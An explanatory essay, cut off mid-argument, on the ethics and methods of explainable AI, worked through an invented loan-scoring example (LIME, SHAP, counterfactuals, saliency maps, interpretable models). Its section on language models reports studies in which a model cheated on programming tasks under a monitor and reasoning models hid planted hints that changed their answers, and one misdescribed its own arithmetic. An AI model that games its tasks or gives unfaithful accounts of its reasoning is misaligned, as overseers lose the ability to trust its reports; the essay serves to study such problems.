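# The Ethics of Explainable AI: Fairness, Transparency, Privacy and Safety in Deployed Systems

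## What an AI deployment must guarantee, and what explainable AI is

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods that show people why an AI system gave a particular output, or how the system behaves in general. These methods became more necessary as AI systems grew more complex. A person can follow the arithmetic of a small statistical model, but a deep neural network may pass its inputs through millions of learned numbers, and even its engineers cannot simply read off why it produced one answer rather than another. Banks, hospitals, employers and public authorities use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, an interview or a benefit. Under laws and ethical guidelines, these organisations are expected to guarantee that their systems are fair, transparent, respectful of privacy and safe. Researchers disagree about how much explanations can contribute to that guarantee.

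An invented lender makes the problem concrete. It scores every applicant with one formula:

Score = 10 × monthly income in thousand euros − 15 × missed payments + 2 × years at current address

Anyone with 30 points or more gets the loan. Ana earns 3,000 euros a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for four years. Her score is 30 − 15 + 8 = 23, so the lender refuses her.

The formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. A neural network with several hundred inputs would also have produced a number and led the lender to refuse Ana's application, but it would have been too complex to follow directly. Somebody would have had to compute a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after the fact, which can be wrong about the model.

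### Who needs to know what

Suppose a software firm built the formula and sold it to the lender. The firm is the provider, the organisation that builds an AI system or puts it on the market. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Ana is the affected person. A loan officer who reviews the scores and can overrule them is the human overseer. The regulator is the public authority that checks whether the provider and deployer obey the law.

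The provider's engineers need to know what the model computes in enough detail to find faults in it. The lender needs to know whether the score works for its applicants, who may differ from the people whose records the provider used to build it. The loan officer must judge whether to follow the score for a particular applicant. Ana needs to know that a formula was involved, what counted against her, whether any of it was mistaken, and what she could change. The regulator needs records and test results covering all the applicants, because a single file is of little use to it.

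*Survey on AI Ethics* (Mbiazi, Bhange and colleagues, 2023) draws similar distinctions. It notes that expert users, such as the loan officer, may be held legally and ethically responsible for acting on a system's predictions, even though the predictions are about other people. The survey adds lawyers and courts, who want to establish who is responsible when a system does damage.

One explanation will rarely suit all of these people. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) contrasts an engineer, who may care most about faithfulness (how closely an explanation matches what the model computed), with an end user, who may prefer a short explanation even if it leaves out detail.

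### The four requirements

Fairness requires that a deployed system not put people at a disadvantage because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law forbids discrimination. The lender can check this by comparing how often it refuses men and women, and how often it refuses people in each group who would have repaid, though wrongful refusals are hard to count because nobody sees a refused applicant repay. Leaving the characteristic out of the formula does not guarantee fairness, since years at an address may carry information about who arrived in the country recently. A system can also be unfair when its predictions are roughly balanced across groups. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an extract from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that such a system may still be inaccessible to people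 with disabilities.

Transparency is the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs. A regulator could test a lender's transparency by asking an ordinary loan applicant to find out, from what the lender provides, whether a formula scored her, what data it used and how often it errs. Companies use the word loosely. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, compared the published principles of six large firms and found that Samsung promises transparency only where it does not compromise competitiveness, while Meta's policy is mainly about how the company uses data.

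In the broad sense, which NIST adopts, privacy covers freedom from intrusion and people's control over what others learn about them. Baker and Xiang use a technical sense, in which sensitive information that goes into building or running a system stays private and nobody can extract it from the finished model. An auditor can check for leaks by attacking the model, for instance with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. A lender could pass such a test and still have violated its applicants' privacy in the broad sense, for example by buying their browsing histories without asking them.

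A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. NIST takes this definition from an international standard, and recommends that organisations simulate the system and test it in its field of use, monitor it as it runs, and make sure that people can intervene or shut it down. Even in a lending office, a small fault can do harm. If a clerk enters Ana's income as 3,000 instead of 3, her score becomes 29,993, and she receives a loan that she may be unable to repay. Many frameworks merge safety with robustness, the ability of a system to keep performing under changed or hostile conditions. Baker and Xiang keep them separate because a robust system could be designed to do harm.

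### How these values became standard

By the late 2010s, so many bodies had issued principles for AI that Floridi and Cowls, two philosophers of technology, feared a "market for principles" in which organisations would choose the ones they liked. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compared six prominent lists, including the Montreal Declaration and a code that a UK House of Lords committee had proposed. Most of the 47 principles in these lists fitted under four headings that medical ethics already used: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. Privacy, which five of the six lists included, came under avoiding harm, and fairness under justice.

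All six lists also called, in different words, for people to be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them. The other four principles did not cover this, so Floridi and Cowls added a fifth, explicability. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed the term. Explicability combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

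They also gave explicability the role of making the other four principles achievable. People must understand what good or harm a system is doing before they can promote the good or prevent the harm. They must know how it would act in their place before they can sensibly decide whether to delegate to it. And justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable when something goes badly wrong, which requires knowing why it went wrong. This argument is reasonable, but readers sometimes take too much from it, because explicability is wider than XAI. A method that splits Ana's score into its parts helps to explain how the formula works, but it doesn't establish whether the software firm or the lender must answer for it. Likewise, finding out what harm a system is doing to society mostly requires following up with the people it affected.

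In Europe the standard list came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out its seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
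- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Under these requirements, explanation is part of transparency, and organisations should explain a system's decisions in a way that suits the person concerned. In July 2020, after a trial period, the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves.

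Later lists look much the same. Baker and Xiang examined 18 frameworks, four from academic papers, eight from governments and political bodies, and six from companies. Fairness and privacy appeared in all 18, transparency in 17, and safety in 16. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still gives nearly the same list as the European one when it describes the practices that should accompany technical work on fairness. However, some of this agreement is only in wording. Some of the governments that demand fairness never define it, and Floridi and Cowls had already warned that different documents often use similar terms to mean different things.

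### Information about a system and explanation of a decision

Transparency causes the most confusion of the four because people use the word for both openness about a system and the explanation of a single output. Openness about the lender's system would mean telling applicants that a formula scores them, what data it uses, where the data come from and how well the score has predicted repayment in tests. Explaining Ana's score would mean telling her why she got 23.

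*Guidelines for the Ethical Use of AI and Big Data Systems*, by Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, defines transparency as having, or being able to get, information about a system, and explainability as being able to understand why the system behaves as it does. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, draws a similar distinction in *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute as practical advice for organisations that explain AI decisions to the people affected. According to the legal news service Out-Law News, the guidance separates process-based explanations, which concern how an organisation governed the system's design and use, from outcome-based explanations, which concern what happened in a particular decision. NIST distinguishes three terms: transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability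 why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

The lender could provide either kind of information without the other. It might publish excellent test results but tell Ana nothing about her own case. Or it might truthfully tell her that the missed payment lowered her score by 15 points, without disclosing that it never tested the score on self-employed applicants. The two kinds of information overlap when an XAI method describes a model's general behaviour. Publishing the whole formula would provide both, but this wouldn't work for a complex model.

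The ambiguity also affects how people read the law. According to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), the European Union's AI Act treats transparency as a means of promoting human rights, whereas XAI research uses the word more narrowly, to mean revealing an algorithm's properties. A provider that buys an explanation tool could therefore believe it has dealt with transparency when it has dealt with only a small part of it.

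### Two views of what explanation can do

Baker and Xiang make the strongest claim for XAI, concluding that responsible AI could not exist without it. Their six pillars of responsible AI are fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. Earlier frameworks usually treated explainability as another pillar or as part of transparency, but Baker and Xiang treat it as the foundation of all six.

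They support their case with a survey of applications. On fairness, they argue that developers have to find a bias before they can correct it, and give the hypothetical example of a home-loan application where an explanation shows that the applicant's gender contributed most to the refusal. On safety, they cite work in intensive care, where clinicians deciding when to take a patient off a ventilator can check whether a model relied on the signs they would expect. On transparency, they cite studies of users' opinions, including one in which radiologists rated a chest X-ray classifier as easier to understand when it came with explanations.

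The home-loan example works because gender is among the inputs. Ana's lender does not ask for gender, so no faithful explanation of her score could name it, however often the lender refuses women. Privacy is an even harder case for Baker and Xiang, who concede that XAI helps with it only indirectly. Techniques that protect personal data during training tend to make models more opaque, but several studies found that explanation methods still gave meaningful results on models trained this way. An organisation can therefore have both privacy and explanations, but this does not show that explanations protect privacy. Baker and Xiang also report that attacks on image classifiers succeeded slightly more often when the classifiers came with explanations.

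More recent work makes weaker versions of the claim. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) puts explainability first among the requirements for trustworthiness, but also lists stability, responsibility and human-centred design. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) recommends XAI to companies as a tool for reducing risk, saving time in audits and building trust, "not an end in itself".

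Critics think even this is too much to expect of the methods. Pi accepts that explainability is pivotal but argues that it is not enough by itself. On fairness, researchers have built biased models for which popular explanation methods return innocuous explanations. Even an accurate explanation typically shows only whether a model relies on features tied to a protected characteristic, not whether the underlying data are free of bias. On privacy, revealing more about a model may also reveal more about the people in the data. Pi also considers contestability, a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Many scholars think this requires an explanation, but they have not agreed on what the explanation must contain.

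*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) goes further, arguing that many aspects of fairness and justice, such as differences in power, the framing of the problem and the sourcing of data, lie entirely outside what XAI can address. For example, an explanation of the lender's formula can show that Ana earned 8 points for four years at one address, but the lender has to decide whether it should reward people for staying at one address, and defend that decision.

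Baker and Xiang hold that responsible AI needs explanation, and Pi holds that explanation is not enough for responsible AI. They could both be right. A value that an organisation can secure and verify without explaining any output would count against Baker and Xiang's claim. Equal refusal rates may be such a value, since an auditor can count refusals without seeing the formula. NIST takes a position in between, holding that a transparent system is not necessarily fair or private, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is. Its framework treats validity and reliability as the basis of trustworthiness, while Baker and Xiang give that role to explainability.

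Counting outcomes can also miss unfairness, which is perhaps the best argument for XAI. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes models whose outputs satisfy every standard fairness criterion while the reasoning behind them is unfair. Detecting this requires examining the reasoning, although the survey expresses doubt that post-hoc explanations are good enough to certify that reasoning as fair.

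## How explanations of AI decisions are produced

Whether post-hoc explanations deserve that doubt depends partly on the method used to compute them. Most methods produce local explanations, which cover one output at a time, rather than global ones, which describe the model's general behaviour. Some methods require only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs, so a regulator could apply them to the lender's software without seeing the code. Others require access to the numbers inside the model. Ana's formula needs none of these methods, but it is a good test case because a reader can check each method's answer against the arithmetic.

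### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the reasoning that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the case into components that a person can understand, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
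2. Make thousands of variations of the case by switching random components off, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run every variation through the model and record its output.
4. Give each variation a weight that shrinks quickly as it becomes less similar to the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted results, with a limit on how many components it may use.

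In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, the sum runs over the variations z, each with weight π(z), and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The output is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution.

Switching off one of Ana's inputs here means replacing it with the average applicant's value. The average applicant earns 3,500 euros a month, has missed 0.4 payments and has lived at one address for six years, which gives a score of 35 − 6 + 12 = 41. Ana's three inputs can be switched on or off in eight combinations. Giving her the average number of missed payments, for example, raises her score from 23 to 32. A single linear formula gives the score for all eight combinations. It starts at 41 and subtracts 5 if the income is Ana's own, 9 if the missed payments are, and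 4 if the years at the address are.

The simple model fits perfectly only because the lender's formula is itself a sum. A model that is highly nonlinear near Ana may have no faithful linear explanation, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the simple model fits. The choice of components also limits what LIME can find. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", switching patches on and off will not reveal that it relies on the sepia colour, because the colour is in every patch.

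To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten features for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that the classifiers used. This check is possible only when the features a model uses are already known. They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. After they saw LIME's highlights on the same images, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. Because the same students answered both times, some of the change may come from seeing the images again, but probably not most of it.

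### Shapley values: dividing an output among the inputs

LIME's weights for the variations are a matter of choice, and different choices can give different explanations of the same output. Shapley values remove some of this freedom. In game theory they divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part, when what each person adds depends on who else is there. In XAI the inputs take the place of the people and the model's output takes the place of the proceeds. Input i receives

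φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the size of that set, and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore an average: add the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and record what input i changes each time.

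Measuring how much each input contributed to a decision requires defining the model's output when some inputs are unknown. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed using the model's average output over cases that share the known values, and named the resulting measure SHAP. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

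| Input | Ana | Average | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousand euros) | 3 | 3.5 | 10 × (3 − 3.5) | −5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −15 × (1 − 0.4) | −9 |
| Years at address | 4 | 6 | 2 × (4 − 6) | −4 |

The attributions sum to −18, the difference between Ana's score of 23 and the average of 41. Her missed payment lowered her score by 15 points compared with a clean record, but by only 9 compared with the average, which includes applicants who also missed payments. Both numbers are correct, so the lender has to tell her which comparison it made.

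The averaging over orders makes no difference to Ana's score, because each input adds the same amount whenever it joins. It does matter for the decision. Start with the average applicant, whom the lender accepts, and swap in Ana's values one at a time. In four of the six possible orders, the missed payment is the change that turns acceptance into refusal. Income does so in one order and years at the address in one. The missed payment thus accounts for half of the lost points but two-thirds of the refusal. (A calculation that averaged decisions over real applicants, instead of filling in average values, could give other shares.)

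Lundberg and Lee used earlier results in game theory to show that only one attribution of this additive kind has three properties: the attributions add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also found the weights that make LIME's fit return Shapley values. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with every input and passes a million at 20, so software usually takes a sample and often assumes that the inputs vary independently. The uniqueness proof does not determine which assumptions or comparison data to use, and Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) point out in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* that LIME and SHAP are both sensitive to these choices.

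### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that would have worked

Unlike attributions, a counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Ana was seven points short of getting the loan. She would have got it with an income of 3,700 euros (37 − 15 + 8 = 30) or with 7.5 years at her address (30 − 15 + 15 = 30). With no missed payment, she would have scored 38.

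For a model that nobody can solve by hand, software has to search. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set the search up as an optimisation:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, x′ the altered data, f(x′) the resulting score and y′ the score she needs. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises changing her data. The software repeatedly solves for x′ and increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. The search adjusts the data while holding the model's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training. Starting from several random points can produce several counterfactuals.

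The distance d decides what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far applicants typically lie from the median on input k. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand. Suppose the MAD is 1 for income, in thousands of euros, and 2.5 for years at an address. Then Ana's income change has length 0.7 and her address change 1.4, and the software reports the income. If the MAD for years were 7, the address change would have length 0.5 and the software would report that instead, though nothing about Ana or the formula would be different. Missed payments break the calculation altogether. An average of 0.4 means that at least 60% of applicants have missed none, so the median and the MAD are both zero, and the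 distance divides by zero. The lender would have to pick another scale.

Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. When they used plain squared distance, the search produced values such as 0.3 for race, which the data recorded as either 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it produced an absurd grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. Scaling each input by its spread fixed this. The final counterfactuals changed only the exam score for white students but also changed race for Black students, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

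The smallest change that would alter a decision is not always the most useful one to know. Ana can look for better-paid work, but she can only wait to reach three and a half years at her address. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals. These describe the model and don't require any knowledge of causes. In another of their examples, a woman learns the insulin level at which a network would put her diabetes risk at about 0.5, but not whether changing her insulin would make her healthier.

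### Saliency maps: which parts of an image mattered

A photograph may have a million pixels, too many for a table of attributions to be usable, so a saliency map displays the attributions as a picture. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) use a network that gives every possible label a score for an image. They compute the derivative of one label's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation, also used to calculate adjustments during training, computes all these derivatives in one pass. The map is bright where the derivative is large, whether positive or negative. For a colour image, it uses the largest magnitude among each pixel's red, green and blue derivatives.

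Much like LIME, a saliency map relies on the score being approximately a linear formula in the pixels near the given image, with the derivatives as its weights. In the lender's formula, the derivatives are 10, −15 and 2 for every applicant. A saliency map therefore measures how sensitive the score is to each input, whereas Ana's attribution of −5 for income also depends on how far her income is from the average.

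The maps do contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with a network trained only on labels naming the objects. The method failed on 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner, which was also trained on the objects' positions.

Pixel-level maps are noisy, and Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, gives up detail for a clearer picture. It uses one of the network's later layers, which contains small grids that respond to different visual patterns. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that software computes the derivative of the label's score with respect to each value in a grid, then averages these derivatives to get one weight per grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. A hospital could lay this heatmap over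 a chest X-ray to see whether the network was responding to the lung or to a mark at the edge of the film. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports that the heatmaps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

### Models that people can read directly

People can see how an interpretable model reaches a decision without having to estimate it afterwards. The oldest kinds are linear formulas like Ana's, decision trees and lists of if-then rules. But Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that a weight in a linear formula no longer shows an input's separate contribution when the inputs are correlated, as income and years at an address might be.

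A generalised additive model is more flexible. It replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

Score = β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years at address)

where β₀ is a constant. The second missed payment could then cost more than the first, and years at an address could stop counting after the tenth. An explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed, learns these curves from data. It adds up a large number of very small decision trees, each of which looks at one input and corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left. The trees for one input add up to a step-shaped curve that the lender can plot and inspect. To explain Ana's score, the loan officer reads off the heights of three curves and adds them to the constant. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes, the result is an exact account of the prediction.

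A sum of separate curves cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with a model of bicycle rentals. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 to the predicted number of rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off, but an additive model has to blend the two effects into one curve. Explainable boosting machines can include terms for pairs of inputs, but these appear as heatmaps, which are harder to read than curves. In a study of 25 people, participants correctly answered 34% of questions about the effect of the hour using a main curve with heatmaps, and 54% using separate curves for different conditions. The study was small and did not vary the order of the two formats, but it suggests that people can struggle to read even a model that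 counts as interpretable.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. Her main reason is that an explanation which matched a complex model in every case would make that model unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the person affected by a decision cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

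Complicated models also make human error more likely. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, requires more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half the files will contain an error. Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule list that predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The two were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

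Rudin's proposed rule, which is narrower than her title, would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the deployer would have to prove that no such model exists. Rudin also offers a weaker version, under which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

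Rudin's argument from faithfulness works best against explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do. A counterfactual such as "With an income of 3,700 euros you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a neural network without reproducing the rest of it. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is that they don't help an official who must combine the score with facts the model lacks, such as the seriousness of the current crime. Her COMPAS comparison also has a limit, which she partly acknowledges. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Its failure to beat three rules is therefore a good argument against secrecy, but weak evidence about what complex models can add.

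The usual reply to Rudin is that interpretable models are less accurate. Mumuni and Mumuni say that accuracy generally falls as interpretability rises, though they accept that simple models do well on simpler problems. Rudin says it is a myth that this trade-off is necessary, particularly for tables of meaningful inputs like the lender's. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team far more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it.

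In recent tests, *Interpretability-by-Design* compared additive models with XGBoost, a widely used black box that combines many decision trees, on 24 tables of real data. XGBoost beat a purely additive model on 12 of the 14 tables that involved predicting a quantity, but on only 5 of the 10 that involved choosing between two outcomes, such as repayment and default. Allowing different curves under different conditions closed roughly a third of the gap. The common claim that explainable boosting machines match XGBoost, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* repeats, therefore seems fairly reliable for many yes-or-no decisions but unreliable for predicting quantities, at least without pair terms.

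*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose the most accuracy where many inputs interact, but are still competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. In an artificial dataset where the effect of one input depended on two others, the additive model in *Interpretability-by-Design* explained only 48% of the variation. Adding terms for pairs of inputs raised this to 71%, and a model that could represent the three-way interaction reached 99%. The researchers built that dataset to expose the weakness, and real lending data may not contain interactions like this.

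A lender that wants an interpretable model will probably have to try several. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula, usually performed best. For yes-or-no decisions, the ranking of methods varied across datasets, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best. The study did not include black-box models, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing an interpretable one. Methods that search for the simplest possible model took much longer to train.

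For decisions based on tabular data, this evidence favours at least the weaker of Rudin's proposals. The lender may lose no accuracy by using an interpretable model, but it can find out only by testing both kinds of model on its own applicants' data. The case for interpretable models is harder to make for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages. She still believes that designers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy.

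### Language models: written reasons and internal analysis

A large language model is a neural network that generates text a word or part of a word at a time. No interpretable model can do the same work. People can explain a language model's output by reading the reasons it writes or by studying its internal computations.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate each word from the prompt and everything they have already written, so earlier steps can influence the answer. If the lender gave Ana's file to such a model, the model would return a paragraph that anyone could read, perhaps one that mentions her missed payment.

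Written reasoning is already useful for supervision. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to watch for cheating by another that was learning to solve programming tasks. The monitor caught considerably more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. However, a model does not have to write down everything that influenced it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), two models usually left out a planted hint that had changed their answers. If the model gave Ana's missed payment as its reason, the lender could check by removing the missed payment from her file and running the model again. If the recommendation stayed the same, the missed payment did not decide the case by itself.

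Internal analysis starts from the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt. Because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things, researchers train a second, simpler network to rewrite these numbers as a much larger set of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They trace which features strengthen or weaken others on the way to the answer. They then test this account by altering a feature and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

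In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested an explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached an answer by changing the model's internal features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active between the mention of Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. Such interventions are much stronger evidence than a plausible story about the network, because the result could have contradicted the explanation.

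The same work compared a model's own account of its reasoning with an analysis of its internal computation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the one. Internal analysis can therefore correct a model's own account, but the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take an expert hours, so a lender could not have done this for every applicant.

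## How explanations go wrong or are made to mislead

An explanation can sound right and still be wrong, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added two numbers by carrying the one. Often nobody intends to mislead. The explanation method may be a poor fit for the model, or two reasonable methods may be designed to answer different questions. But an organisation that has to explain its decisions may not want people to learn the real reason.

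### How to test an explanation

Sovrano and colleagues divide faithfulness into three parts. An explanation should include only inputs that influenced the output, leave out only inputs that had no influence, and cover the model's full reasoning. Suppose the lender tells Ana that it refused her because of "one missed payment". This explanation passes the first test, because the missed payment did lower her score. It fails the other two because her income and her years at the address also counted.

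Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew, which is impossible for the models that most need explaining. A common substitute is to replace the input that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes more than when other inputs are replaced. Replacing Ana's missed payments with the average raises her score by 9 points, compared with 5 for her income and 4 for her years at the address, so SHAP's ranking of her inputs passes this test.

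With a complex model, replacing an input may create a case unlike anything in the training data, so an odd output may not mean much. A test called Remove and Retrain avoids this by retraining the model without the inputs that the explanation ranked highest. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the underlying model, and without access they cannot retrain it. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that made the decision.

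Stability tests check whether an explanation stays much the same when the case changes in ways that shouldn't matter. If Ana earned ten euros more, her explanation should hardly change. LIME does badly here because it draws its variations at random, so running it twice on the same case can give two different explanations. Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4, though these are expert ratings, not measurements. Stability also doesn't prove faithfulness, since a program that told every refused applicant "low income" would be perfectly stable, whatever the real reasons for the refusals.

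Checking whether an explanation looks sensible is a weak test. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a classifier to diagnose breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained another classifier of the same kind on random diagnoses. It was hard to tell from the SHAP explanations which classifier had learned anything.

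### Why two methods rank the same inputs differently

A popular alternative to SHAP multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to it. For Ana, the two methods give these results:

| Input | Derivative × input | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 10 × 3 = 30 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −15 × 1 = −15 | −9 |
| Years at address | 2 × 4 = 8 | −4 |

Multiplying each input by its derivative makes income the most important input and counts it in Ana's favour. SHAP puts the missed payment first and counts her income against her. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the first method compares Ana with an imaginary applicant who has zero for every input, while SHAP compares her with the average applicant.

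Krishna and colleagues call this the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into it. The interviewees expected different methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction, though not to produce the same numbers. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures of agreement. By three of these measures, Ana's two explanations agree on the rank of one of the three inputs (years at address), on the sign of another (missed payments), and on both rank and sign for none.

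They then applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for a model that classified news articles, where most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

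In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. It would have been better to ask what each method compares the case with, and whether that comparison answers the question. This would settle the disagreement about Ana, but it would not help when a method's approximations are inaccurate.

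Correlated inputs cause a further problem that no explanation method can remove. Suppose the lender also records rent, and rent rises almost exactly with income. Training the same kind of model twice could produce two equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on rent. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and rent first for the other, so it can change when the lender retrains. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The only other option is to leave income and rent unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once under these conditions, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof.

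### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can tell people how a model would respond to a change. They proved that for a large family of methods, including SHAP, it sometimes cannot do so any better than guessing. The family has two defining properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up as Ana's SHAP values did, to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the comparison data:

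Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. Together these properties mean that, in such a model, the attribution for income is the points Ana gets for her income minus the average points the comparison applicants get for theirs.

This average is the source of the trouble. Suppose half the comparison applicants earn 2,000 euros a month and half earn 5,000. The lender gives 10 points per thousand euros up to 4,000, so Ana gets 30 points for her 3,000, but it could treat higher incomes in various ways:

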